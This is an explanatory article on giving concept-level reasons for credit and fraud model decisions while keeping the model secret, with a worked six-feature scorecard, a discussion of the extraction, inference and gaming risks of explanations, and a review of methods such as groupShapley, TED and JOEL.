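# Explaining a Model's Decisions in General Concepts While Keeping the Model Secret

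## Why a decision may need explaining while the model stays secret

Banks, insurers, landlords and employers use predictive models to help decide whom to accept. Such a model is a formula, usually fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a person into a number, such as the chance that they will repay a loan. When a lender refuses someone because of that number, the person generally wants to know why, and the law in the United States and the European Union entitles them to some kind of answer. The lender has paid to build the model and does not want competitors or applicants to have it. A concept-level explanation is one attempt to meet both needs. The lender gives its reasons in broad, familiar categories, such as "existing debt" or "payment record", and keeps the inputs and the arithmetic secret.

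An applicant who is told the reason for a decision can act on it. According to *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025), people can check that the data about them are right, appeal if the logic looks faulty, consider legal action, improve their situation, or go back to the lender for more information. Someone whose file wrongly shows a missed payment is unlikely to look for the error unless they learn that missed payments affected the decision.

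Lenders have partly commercial reasons for keeping their models secret. A proprietary model loses its value once others can copy it, and they can do so without breaking into the lender's systems. In model extraction, an attacker submits many applications, records the answers and uses them to train a surrogate model, which imitates the original. (Researchers also build surrogate models to explain complicated ones.) Another worry is that applicants will game the model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists protection against gaming among the reasons partial explanations appeal to businesses. An applicant who learns that card spending at pawn shops lowers the score can start paying cash there, which improves the score without changing the risk.

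Courts have sometimes allowed secrecy. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, software for predicting reoffending in the United States. Judges accepted its proprietary status as sufficient reason for the lack of an explanation when the decision had a separate rationale.

### A model with six inputs

An invented credit model illustrates the conflict. It uses six inputs, called features. The lender puts months and money on one scale by measuring each feature in standard deviations from the average applicant, so 0 means average and +1 means above average by a typical margin. Each feature has a weight, which is how much the score rises or falls when the feature increases by one standard deviation.

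| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (share of the card limit in use) | −0.8 | +1.5 | −1.2 |
| Open instalment loans | −0.3 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Missed payments in the past year | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Months since last missed payment | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Months at address | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Pawn-shop spending | −0.9 | +1.0 | −0.9 |

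Each contribution is a weight multiplied by a value, and the six contributions add up to −2.1. The lender then adds an intercept of +1.0, which is the score of an applicant with average values throughout, and gets −1.1. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns that score into the model's prediction, an approval probability of 0.25. The lender refuses the loan because this is below the threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero. The average applicant would have had a probability of 0.73 and received the loan.

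A conventional logistic scorecard uses the same arithmetic, adding up one contribution per characteristic, as Sudjianto and Burakov explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026).

### What a contribution means

The last column of the table is a feature attribution: a list of how much each feature pushed one prediction up or down. Here it coincides with the Shapley value, a widely used method that comes from game theory. To compute a Shapley value, one starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, notes how far the expected score moves at each step, and averages a feature's steps over every possible order of revealing. In most models the order matters. In a linear model (one that only multiplies and adds, like the score here) with independent features it makes no difference, because revealing card utilisation moves the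 expected score by the same amount whether it comes first or last. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* supplies the proof, and the formula shrinks to weight times distance from the average:

φⱼ = βⱼ (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

where βⱼ is the weight of feature j, xⱼ the applicant's value and E[xⱼ] the average value, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) writes it for linear regression. All the averages in the worked model are zero, so card utilisation gets −0.8 × (1.5 − 0) = −1.2. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey of methods with an application to insurance, adds a handy check: the contributions must sum to the gap between this prediction and the average one. In score units that is −1.1 minus +1.0, or −2.1, as it should be.

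The features in real credit data are not independent. For example, someone who has missed several payments this year cannot also have gone many years without missing one. A lender can still calculate as though the features were independent, as in the table, but this is a convention, and other conventions would split the −2.1 differently.

A feature with a large weight can contribute little to a particular decision. Missed payments have the largest weight in the table, but they lower this applicant's score by only 0.4 because the applicant is close to average on them. A list of the model's most important features in general may therefore explain one person's refusal poorly.

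The largest contribution also depends on the comparison group. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov took an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53 percent card utilisation. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, delinquency was the largest part of the shortfall. When they compared the same applicant, under the same model, with passing applicants who had similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27 percent, revolving credit was the largest part. Similarly, if the lender in the worked model compared the applicant with a group that had average card utilisation but pawn-shop spending of −0.5, the pawn-shop contribution would become −0.9 × 1.5 = −1.35 and overtake the card contribution. So even a complete and honest list of contributions depends on the lender's choice of comparison group.

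### From features to concepts

A letter that gives a customer six numbers in standard deviations explains a decision badly. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) report in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that end users find feature-based explanations hard to understand, although researchers find them useful. The alternative is to explain the decision in concepts, which are categories people already use that each cover several features or a pattern in them. The idea has roots in image recognition, where a viewer learns very little from scores for single pixels. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) gives the example of a police van, which a person recognises by its wheel and its police logo.

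In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) at IBM proposed something close to the modern version for loans. An expert adds a reason, such as "too much existing debt", to the decision in every training case, and a model is trained to predict both. The reason need not refer to any particular input. The paper lists intellectual property protection among the advantages, since the customer never sees how the algorithm works. But the model learns the reasons from experts' labels, so a high score shows that its predicted reasons match the experts'. The refusal may still have been based on something else.

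Lenders can also base explanations more closely on the model's calculations. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo group related features into factors that a lender can communicate to an applicant, then calculate each factor's contribution and report the largest. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine this procedure for writing adverse action notices, the statements of reasons that US lenders owe people they turn down or treat less favourably. They focus on fidelity, also called faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model did for that person.

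In the worked model, "existing debt" would naturally cover card utilisation and open instalment loans, and "payment record" would cover the two features about missed payments. Months at address could go under something like "stability". Pawn-shop spending doesn't fit well under any general concept, and it is probably the feature the lender would least like to reveal.

### The ladder of disclosure

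Between a bare refusal and the whole formula a lender can stop at several points.

| What the lender discloses | What the applicant in the worked model would receive |
|---|---|
| Decision only | "Refused" |
| Concepts | "Existing debt and payment record counted against you" |
| Named features | "Card utilisation and pawn-shop spending counted against you" |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With card utilisation at 0.1 instead of 1.5, we would have approved the loan" |
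| Feature attribution | All six contributions |
| Full formula | Six weights, the intercept, the threshold, and the averages and standard deviations behind the scaled values |

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the decision to change. The one in the table is correct, because card utilisation of 0.1 contributes −0.08 instead of −1.2, which raises the score to +0.02. The rungs are only roughly in order, since a counterfactual gives exact information about one feature while a list of named features gives vague information about several.

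More specific explanations tend to be more useful, but they also tend to reveal more about the model. Barocas and colleagues contrast the vague reasons that US creditors typically give, such as insufficient income for the credit requested, with a counterfactual that tells the applicant that $5,000 more income would have been enough. The counterfactual is more useful to the applicant, but also to a competitor. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) warns that counterfactuals are likely to reveal the exact cut-offs of models built on sharp thresholds, and suggests softer wording such as "slightly more" as a partial remedy.

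A full attribution more or less ends the secrecy of a linear model. Anyone who knows that a standardised value of 1.5 produced a contribution of −1.2 can divide the contribution by the value to get the weight. Applicants know their card balances and limits, not their standardised values, but two applicants with different utilisation can compare letters and solve for the two unknowns, the average and the weight per percentage point. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, note that a single gradient explanation, which shows how steeply the score changes with each feature, is enough to recover every weight of a linear model.

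Credit scoring companies explain their models in different levels of detail. FICO, whose scores are the most widely used in the United States, lists five categories and their approximate shares in *Introduction to Credit Scoring*: payment history counts for 35 percent, the amount a person owes for 30, how long they have used credit for 15, and new borrowing and the variety of credit types for 10 each. The document does not include the formula, and it cautions that the importance of any factor depends on the rest of a person's credit report. These percentages describe the score in general but don't explain why a particular person was refused credit. For that, FICO sends lenders a few "score factors" with each score, which are the top reasons the person received it.

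The German credit bureau SCHUFA discloses nearly everything about how its new score is calculated. The score runs from 100 to 999 and consists of twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that anyone can add up. According to PwC Legal, the twelve criteria replace about 250 data points, and a person with no payment disruptions gets 264 points for that.

### Interpretable and transparent

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv, reviews cases that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. People reported that their rating had dropped with the change of system although their finances had not changed. They also said they could not find out which factors were responsible, even though SCHUFA calls its score the first completely transparent one in the world. These were unusually striking cases, and vzbv warns that they do not show how common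 the problem is. Some complaints were instead about why a factor should count at all. One person understood that housing affected the score but asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Someone could ask the same about months at address in the worked model.

A model is transparent if all of it is open to view. It is interpretable, as the word is used here, if a person can follow the reason for a decision. Zhong and colleagues argue that lenders need models that are interpretable but not transparent, and that the reason given must be part of the model's real logic. Their method, Faithful Defense, gives a true reason that covers as few other people as possible. They reject attributions such as Shapley values because a list of important features leaves out how the model combines them. This objection is weak for the worked model, which combines its features by simple addition, but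 strong for a model in which high card use is harmful only for people with short credit histories.

The literature uses "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. Allana and colleagues give "transparent models" as another name for interpretable ones. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) cites authors who hold that an interpretable model must be transparent, while a merely comprehensible one may be opaque. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency, or how the model works, from explanations produced afterwards. The US standards institute NIST, in a framework it is now revising, ties transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" and interpretability to "why". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also asks organisations to consider the need to safeguard proprietary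 information when they make a system more transparent.

### Three questions about one letter

Suppose the lender explains the decision in general concepts, writing that existing debt and payment record counted against the application. The debt that lowered the score was on the applicant's credit cards, but the applicant may think "existing debt" means their instalment loans and rush to pay one off. They already have fewer loans than average, which raised their score.

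The letter leaves out pawn-shop spending, which lowered the score by 0.9, more than the two payment features combined.

The lender can say that leaving a feature out of the letter protects something its competitors have not thought of. The applicant can answer that they would have contested that very feature. Zhong and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough queries can build a copy of the model from its decisions alone. Leakage is therefore what an explanation reveals about the model or its data beyond what the prediction already reveals. Oksuz and colleagues would measure it by comparing how the same attacker performs with and without the letter.

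## Deciding what to protect and against whom

Before a lender writes any explanations, it has to decide which part of the model to keep secret, because explanations in general concepts conceal some parts well and others hardly at all. In the worked model, the lender might want to hide which features it uses, especially pawn-shop spending. It might be willing to name the features but want to hide their weights and the approval threshold. It might care mostly about protecting the whole function, the rule that turns any application into a decision. It might also want to protect its training data, the records of past borrowers that it used to fit the weights.

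An outsider can obtain one of these without the others. A competitor who trains a good surrogate on the lender's decisions has nearly the whole function without seeing any weights. An employee who mentions at a conference that pawn shops predict default reveals an idea but not the formula.

A competitor wants the whole function, or a feature nobody else has thought of, and can take a long time and submit many test applications to get it. An applicant who wants to game the model needs only one feature they can easily change and a rough idea of how far to change it.

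Other opponents want to learn about a person rather than the model. In membership inference, as Oksuz and colleagues define it, the opponent works out whether someone's record was in the training data. This would embarrass the person if, say, the lender had trained a model only on customers in arrears. In model inversion, the opponent reconstructs all or part of a record. That record can belong to the applicant who received the explanation, even if the applicant is not in the training data. Duddu and Boutet, whose work the survey covers, inferred attributes such as race or sex from explanations, even when the model never used those attributes, because other features were correlated with them.

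A defence against one opponent can be useless against another. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise during training so that no single record makes much difference to the model, which limits what anyone can learn about past borrowers. But Oksuz and colleagues point out that a competitor can still copy the resulting model, and that the method does not automatically protect a new applicant whose data the explanation describes. They want anyone claiming a defence to state what it protects and which kind of attack it blocks.

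### Five routes to an explanation

They use "route" to mean the way an opponent gets an explanation, and they find five routes in the literature. They recommend cutting down the explanation itself only for the first route. The other entries in the right-hand column below follow partly from their analysis and partly from the worked model.

| Route | What it would look like at a lender | Does a coarser explanation help? |
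|---|---|---|
| Released by the target | The opponent applies and reads the letter | Yes, directly |
| Derived by the attacker | The opponent works out an explanation from decisions alone | Hardly |
| Secondary disclosure | Someone else's letter leaks, or they share it | Partly |
| Privileged access | A developer or auditor uses internal data | No |
| Released global artefact | The lender publishes a simplified model | Perhaps, if the published model is coarser too |

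An opponent who can submit applications and see the decisions can work out how the model weighs its features, even if the lender explains nothing. Suppose the opponent copies the application in the worked model and varies only card utilisation. The decision changes from refusal to approval when utilisation falls by 1.375, from 1.5 to 0.125. If the opponent varies only pawn-shop spending, the decision changes after a fall of about 1.22. A feature with a heavier weight needs a smaller change, so pawn-shop spending counts about 1.125 times as much as card utilisation (1.375 divided by 1.22). Concepts hinder this attack only because an opponent who has never heard of the pawn-shop feature doesn't know to vary it.

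Such applications are awkward to submit in practice because applicants can't set the figures in their own credit files. Submitting them is much easier if the lender offers an online eligibility checker where people type in their own numbers.

The leaked letter is mainly a danger to the applicant. A contribution is the weight times the applicant's value, so an attacker who knows the weight can divide the contribution by it to get the value. Toma and Kikuchi, also in the survey, showed that this reconstruction is exact for linear regression with exact Shapley values. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can first learn the relationship between contributions and values by submitting their own data, as Luo and colleagues did before reconstructing other people's features.

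An applicant's details are harder to work out from a concept total. Existing debt contributes −0.9 in the worked model (−1.2 from the card and +0.3 from having few loans), but an applicant with average card use and far more loans than average could have the same total. A letter with no numbers reveals even less, but it still shows that the person has trouble with debt and late payments, which may be all that a nosy employer wants to know. Oksuz and colleagues recommend guarding against leaks with ordinary precautions such as access controls, encryption and limits on how long the lender keeps the letters.

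Publishing a simplified surrogate model is risky because the lender can't take it back. Naretto and colleagues found that a published surrogate can expose more about who was in the training data than the original model does. Leakage rose with the surrogate's fidelity and with overfitting, so a cruder surrogate would probably leak less.

### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

Secrecy clearly hinders competitors, but whether it stops applicants from gaming the model is more controversial. The argument that it does starts with the lender's need for proxies. No lender can observe whether someone will repay, so it has to rely on proxies such as past missed payments, and there is always a gap between a proxy and what it stands for. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately exploiting that gap to change the model's estimate without changing the characteristic the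 model is trying to measure. For example, someone whose insurer rewards exercise could game the model by strapping their fitness tracker to a dog. Going running would not be gaming, because it improves their health.

They describe four ways of doing this: avoiding assessment, changing conduct, falsifying the data, and joining with others to flood the system with misleading signals. For credit, changing conduct is the most realistic. If a lender uses phone location data, for example, a borrower can leave the phone at home when visiting a casino.

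In the worked model, the applicant could get a loan just by paying cash at pawn shops. If this lowers their recorded spending there from +1.0 to −0.3, its contribution rises from −0.9 to +0.27 and the score from −1.1 to +0.07, so the lender approves.

If many people do this, the feature stops predicting anything. Bambauer and Zarsky expect less accurate credit scores to cause adverse selection (riskier borrowers taking loans priced for safer ones) and tighter credit overall. Applicants who don't game the model subsidise those who do, and those who succeed will often be the wealthier and better educated, who have the time and information to do it.

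Lenders can also use other countermeasures, such as collecting more data, making the model more complicated, changing it often, or switching to features that people can't easily alter. All of these have drawbacks. For example, postcode and occupation are hard to alter, but relying on them shifts the model's errors onto people in poor neighbourhoods and blue-collar jobs. Secrecy seems to have smaller drawbacks, but Bambauer and Zarsky don't argue for it in every case. They see some value in people having some control over how others judge them, and they call their own policy recommendations modest.

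Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that the threat is real but much narrower than the people who invoke it suggest. Disclosure does harm only if the feature is a loose proxy, the applicant can change it with effort or expense that the loan justifies, and the disclosure reveals something the applicant could not have guessed. Applicants already know, for example, that lenders dislike missed payments. Lying is also less of a worry than it seems, because lenders get much of their data from third parties, and a lender that asks for a figure on a form has already disclosed that it probably uses it.

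Some facts about a model, such as the outcome it predicts, can't help anyone game it. If a lender announces whether it is predicting a single late payment or a complete default, applicants can use this only to argue that the lender is predicting the wrong thing. Cofone and Strandburg think lenders should generally disclose the predicted outcome for that reason.

They also think a lender can often list its features safely if it keeps the weights secret. They cite Canadian banks, which have used open criteria for mortgage risk since 2008 without visible gaming, because the criteria are things like income, employment and liquid assets. This is an observation rather than a study, and those features are unusually hard to game. The argument is strongest for complicated models, where an applicant would have to change many features in a coordinated way. It is weaker for a model that adds up six features,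 because an applicant who sees "pawn-shop spending" on the list can start paying cash without knowing that its weight is −0.9.

So the lender in the worked model has a decent case for hiding one feature and a poor case for hiding the rest. Of the rest, months at address and months since the last missed payment improve only with time, and the others are obvious. Cofone and Strandburg would also ask why the lender relies on a feature that stops working once people know about it. They argue that decision makers have their own reasons to exaggerate the threat of gaming, since secrecy also hides weak proxies, bias and corner-cutting.

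### Faking and improving

People can change their behaviour to get a loan without gaming the model. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a person who learns what raises a credit score and starts paying debts on time and borrowing less relative to their salary. Their motive is purely strategic, but they have probably become a better risk, which is good for the lender.

The difference lies in what the person does, and the same feature can allow both. The applicant in the worked model could pay off the credit card out of savings from a tighter budget, and would then really owe less. Or they could take out a new instalment loan and use it to clear the card. Suppose this lowers card utilisation from 1.5 to −0.3 and raises instalment loans from −1.0 to 0. The score gains 1.44 and loses 0.3, which brings it to +0.04 and gets the loan approved, although the applicant owes as much as before.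 (If the new loan is cheaper, they may be slightly more likely to repay, so even this case isn't entirely clean.)

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, credit Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) with studying a version of the problem in which people can change their actual characteristics by investing effort. In such a model, a lender can benefit from applicants' responses by looking for a rule that encourages them to become better borrowers, but applicants can respond this way only if they know roughly what the rule rewards.

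Faking can occasionally make a decision more accurate. If a lender treats pawn-shop purchases as a sign of risk, it will misjudge someone who buys second-hand guitars there but has never missed a payment. By paying cash, that person hides the purchases and corrects the lender's mistake. Bambauer and Zarsky suspect that people call the same manoeuvre cheating when the poor do it and shrewd when the rich do. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) treats the line between "gaming the system" and "honest effort" as a moral judgement.

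### When hiding the rule costs accuracy

Ghalme and colleagues put the genuine improvers aside and assume that every change is gaming. Even then, they find, secrecy can backfire on the lender. Their work belongs to strategic classification, the mathematical study of decision rules whose subjects respond to them. In the standard version the lender announces its rule, and applicants change their features whenever the loan is worth more to them than the change costs. The lender sees this coming and sets the bar higher than it otherwise would. Ghalme and colleagues ask what happens if it sets this higher bar and then keeps it secret, so that applicants have to guess the rule from what happened to people they know. They define

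price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the lender's rule, f̂ is the applicants' guess, and err(f, f̂) is the share of people whom the lender judges wrongly when they respond to the guess. If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

An example with one feature shows why hiding a model can greatly increase its errors. Suppose people who start with a value of 0 or more will repay and the others won't, and that everyone finds it worthwhile to raise their value by up to 2. The lender sets the cutoff at 2. If the cutoff is public, everyone who starts at 0 or above reaches it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes. Now suppose the lender hides the cutoff and applicants guess that it is 1.9. Everyone who starts between 0 and 1.9 moves up only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 see no need to move. The lender refuses all of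 them. If the starting values follow a standard normal distribution, they make up about 48 percent of all applicants and nearly all of those who would repay.

A guess of 2.1 does much less damage. Only good applicants between 0 and 0.1, about 4 percent of the total, lose out, because they wrongly think the bar is out of reach. Real applicants would probably aim a little high to be safe, which would help. But in Ghalme and colleagues' simulation with this distribution, the price of opacity was about 0.5 when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and it levelled off at about 0.3 once they had seen around a hundred.

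They also tested 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using six features that included card utilisation and length of credit history. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have got a loan under a public rule did not get one. Applicants with few connections on the site were especially disadvantaged. In one simulated case, nearly everyone a woman knew had been refused, so she changed her features and was turned down. She would have got the loan if she had changed nothing.

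These results don't show that every lender should publish its model. The applicants' responses were simulated, and the researchers counted people as qualified if Prosper's own risk score was good, not if they repaid. More importantly, the lender in the study had already raised its approval threshold to allow for well-informed applicants. A lender that hasn't done so could well lose accuracy by publishing. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy makes the lender more accurate, and they show that a lender who can predict what applicants will guess can design its rule around those guesses. But the results do undermine the assumption that secrecy is the safe choice, because a lender that hides its model no longer knows how applicants will behave.

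A concept-level letter gives applicants partial knowledge of the decision rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) reviews several ways to model such partial knowledge. In one, applicants respond to a version of the rule that contains random error. In another, they see only the scores of certain other people, perhaps those similar to themselves, which can lead to unfair outcomes for groups with poorer access to examples.

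Concepts give applicants a different kind of partial knowledge, because applicants learn the right direction to move in but not how far to go or exactly which feature to change. An applicant who takes "existing debt" to mean instalment loans gains only 0.3 for each standard deviation they pay off, against 0.8 for the same reduction in card utilisation. The letter keeps applicants from gaming pawn-shop spending, but it can also lead honest applicants to make less effective changes.

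For the lender in the worked model, the choices come out roughly like this:

| Secret | Opponent | Do concepts help? |
|---|---|---|
| That the model uses pawn-shop spending | Competitor, or an applicant who could pay cash | Yes, as long as the concept's name doesn't give the feature away |
| The other five features | Competitor or applicant | Little, because most people could guess them |
| Weights and threshold | Competitor, or an applicant just short of approval | Yes against someone reading letters, hardly against someone who can test many applications |
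| The whole function | Competitor with many test applications | They may slow the copying, but the decisions alone can be enough |
| Training data | Someone asking whether a person's record is in it | Somewhat, but the lender also needs protection during training |
| The applicant's own data | Someone who obtains the letter | Partly: exact values stay hidden, but the general problem doesn't |

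## Turning model inputs into concepts

A lender that wants to hide its model's weights and its use of pawn-shop spending still needs more general concepts to name in the refusal letter. It can come up with them in at least five ways, which differ mainly in whether the stated reason comes from the calculation that produced the refusal.

| Method | What the lender needs | What the applicant learns | Does the reason come from the model's own calculation? |
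|---|---|---|---|
| Add up feature contributions by group | The contributions, and a list of which features belong together | The concepts with the largest totals | Yes, but features within a group can cancel out |
| Train a model on experts' reasons | Past cases with a reason attached to each | The reason an expert would probably have given | Not necessarily |
| Find a concept inside a neural network | The network's internals and some example cases | How sensitive a type of decision is to the concept | Yes, but it describes refusals in general |
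| Make the model decide from concepts | Past cases with every concept labelled, and a new model | The concept scores behind the decision | Yes, if the scores mean what their names suggest |
| Train a second model to explain the first | The first model's scores, and cases with labelled concepts | How much each concept matters in the second model | Only as far as the second model works like the first |

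### Adding up contributions by group

The simplest method starts from the feature attribution. The lender sorts its features into groups, gives each group a name that applicants will recognise, and adds up the contributions in each group. For the applicant in the worked model, this gives three totals.

| Concept | Features and contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | Card utilisation −1.2, open instalment loans +0.3 | −0.9 |
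| Payment record | Missed payments −0.4, months since last missed payment −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Financial stability | Months at address +0.4, pawn-shop spending −0.9 | −0.5 |

The totals still add up to −2.1, and all of them come directly from the model's arithmetic. The lender can publish the names in order of size and keep the numbers secret. If it gives two reasons, they will be existing debt and payment record.

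But financial stability comes last, even though it includes pawn-shop spending, the feature with the second-largest contribution. The applicant's long stay at one address offsets nearly half of that contribution. A lender therefore has a motive to pair a feature it wants to hide with one that usually helps people, though this won't hide the feature from everyone. If the applicant had recently moved and had a value of −1.0 for months at address, financial stability would total −1.3 and come first.

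The same numbers can also support different reasons, depending on how the lender groups them. If it grouped card utilisation with pawn-shop spending and called the result "everyday spending", that concept would total −2.1, the entire shortfall, and the other four features would add up to zero. Neither grouping is dishonest, but an applicant would draw very different conclusions from them.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, suggest grouping features either by what they mean or by how strongly they depend on each other. Grouping by dependence makes sense because Shapley values spread the joint effect of correlated features over all of them, so each one looks unimportant. They say there is no gold standard, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can be informative. Using several groupings is good advice for the lender's own analysts, but for letters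 the lender should probably fix its groups in advance. Otherwise it can pick whichever grouping is most convenient for each applicant.

Jullum and colleagues also warn that grouping can disguise the contribution of a single feature, as their own example shows. They trained a model on 10,302 car insurance records to predict who would make a claim, and sorted its features into personal information, track record and car information. For one driver, a single mother of four with a 27-mile commute, personal information raised the predicted risk the most. They find this unsurprising given her commute and the two children who drive. But the same group includes her sex, her income and her being a single parent. The group's total doesn't show which of these features mattered, so their explanation is a guess.

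Adding up is straightforward in the worked model because the score is a sum and the table treats the features as independent. More generally, there are two ways to calculate a group's contribution. The lender can compute a Shapley value for each feature and add them up afterwards, or it can treat each group as a single unit and reveal all its features at once. Jullum and colleagues prove that the results are the same if the features in different groups are independent and the model has the form

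f(x) = f₁(debt features) + f₂(payment features) + f₃(stability features)

Suppose instead that a model subtracts 0.6 from the score only when someone has all three of high card utilisation, many loans and a recent missed payment. If we compare this person with someone who has none of these, each feature gets a third of the penalty, or −0.2. Adding up the values in each group gives −0.4 for existing debt, which has two of the features, and −0.2 for payment record. If the lender treats each group as a single unit, each gets −0.3. The ranking of reasons can therefore depend on which method the lender chooses, and applicants will never be told about that choice.

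Correlation can also make the two calculations give different results, even in a linear model. In simulations with ten features, Jullum and colleagues found that the difference grew as the features became more correlated. They prefer to treat groups as units, partly because this gives proper Shapley values and partly because it takes much less computation. For 50 features in five groups, an exact calculation takes less than a ten-trillionth of the work of handling each feature separately.

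### Training a model on experts' reasons

TED, the IBM method, predicts a reason along with each decision instead of deriving the reason from the model's arithmetic. Hind and colleagues compare it to training a new loan officer. A supervisor shows the officer applications with the right decision and reason for each, and over time the officer learns to supply both.

Each training case therefore consists of features, a decision and a reason. In the simplest version, the lender merges the decision and reason into one label, such as "refused, too much existing debt" or "refused, insufficient salary". Any ordinary classification method can then learn to predict these labels. For each new application, the model predicts a label, and a final step splits it back into a decision and a reason. Because the model can only give reasons that experts have already used, the lender can give an auditor a complete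 list of possible reasons.

Hind and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, from a dataset FICO released. The data showed who had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments but contained no reasons, so the researchers made some up from two simple rules about credit history. They also changed the recorded outcome wherever it disagreed with the rules. The rules predicted the real outcomes with 72 percent accuracy, so the researchers changed more than a quarter of them.

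On the altered data, the model got 99.6 percent of decisions and 99.4 percent of reasons right. A model trained only on the decisions got 99.2 percent of them right. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that these figures may be artificially high. The figures show that a model can learn reasons that follow simple logic, but they are little evidence of how well it would learn the less consistent judgements of real loan officers.

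Methods taught by experts can give a reason the model did not use, even when they are accurate. Hind and colleagues aim to replicate a human expert's reasoning, not to probe the model's. Suppose people refused loans for "too much existing debt" also tended to spend a lot at pawn shops. A model could learn to predict that reason mostly from pawn-shop spending. It would then refuse someone with modest debts because they shop at pawn shops, and the letter would give their debts as the reason. If few applicants had modest debts but spent a lot at pawn shops, the model would still score well for both its decisions and its reasons.

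Merging the labels prevents the model from approving a loan and giving "too much existing debt" as the reason. But when the model refuses a loan and gives that reason, the debt may still not be the cause.

*Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) tests other versions of TED. In one, a neural network has separate outputs for the decision and the reason. In another, the system finds the most similar past cases and averages their decisions and reasons. One test was to predict how pleasant a molecule smells from about 5,000 chemical measurements, with people's ratings of qualities such as "musky" and "burnt" as the reasons. A reason like "musky" reveals nothing about the measurements, which makes the approach appealing to anyone with a secret model. But a network with separate outputs predicts both muskiness and pleasantness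 from the chemistry, rather than using muskiness to predict pleasantness.

### Taking reasons from old rules

Few organisations have an expert's reason for each of their past decisions. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, found a substitute that takes less work. With the help of fraud analysts, they drew up a taxonomy that groups specific patterns under broader concepts. For example, "malformed addresses" and "malformed name" both come under "suspicious billing shipping".

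The online retailer whose data the researchers used already had hand-written fraud rules. The researchers made about 300 links between these rules and the concepts. For example, if a customer had tried several different cards in the past week, a rule would fire and the transaction would get the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". They labelled 9.3 million transactions this way without anyone reading them. Three analysts also labelled 1,561 transactions by hand.

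Their neural network, JOEL, scores the concepts, then uses those scores to decide whether the transaction is fraudulent. The best version caught 23 percent of fraud in the test data while wrongly flagging 3 percent of legitimate transactions. To assess the concept scores, the researchers used AUC, the chance that a transaction with a given concept gets a higher score for it than a transaction without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

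| Labels used to judge the reasons | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Labels from the old rules | 0.84 |
| Analysts' labels | 0.54 |
| Analysts' labels, after further training on 1,000 of them | 0.61 |

The network was good at predicting which rules would fire, but by the analysts' standards its reasons were hardly better than guesses. For "suspicious items" it scored 0.85 against the rules and 0.29 against the analysts, which is much worse than guessing. The learned concept no longer matched what the analysts meant by the term. An organisation that tested only against the rule labels would have thought its explanations were fine.

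Further training raised "suspicious items" to 0.71, but "good customer history" fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently. If so, more training can't fully fix the problem, because the analysts would first have to agree on what the concepts mean.

Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, looked for a better way to combine the two kinds of label. They had 14 concepts and about 6 million transactions, of which analysts had labelled about 1,300. Of the networks trained only on 842 of the hand-labelled transactions, the best caught about 15 percent of fraud at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Training on millions of rule-labelled transactions raised this to more than 50 percent for most networks, but made the reasons given for their decisions worse.

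The best results came from training on the rule labels first and then adjusting the network with the analysts' labels. Compared with using the analysts' labels alone, this caught about five times as much fraud and improved the reasons by about 9 percent. The researchers froze most of the network during the second stage to preserve its ability to detect fraud.

Both teams deliberately feed the concept scores into the decision. Belém and colleagues warn that a network that learns decisions and concepts together may make decisions that have little to do with its explanations. This warning applies to the version of TED with separate outputs. Feeding the concepts into the decision ties the two more closely, but Balayan and colleagues concede that the network still may not use what a concept means. For example, it could use its "suspicious device" score to represent something else.

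### Finding a concept inside a neural network

An organisation may already have a neural network that works well and not want to retrain it. For such cases, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a test for whether a network is sensitive to a concept it wasn't trained to recognise. They worked mostly with images, and the usual example is whether stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra.

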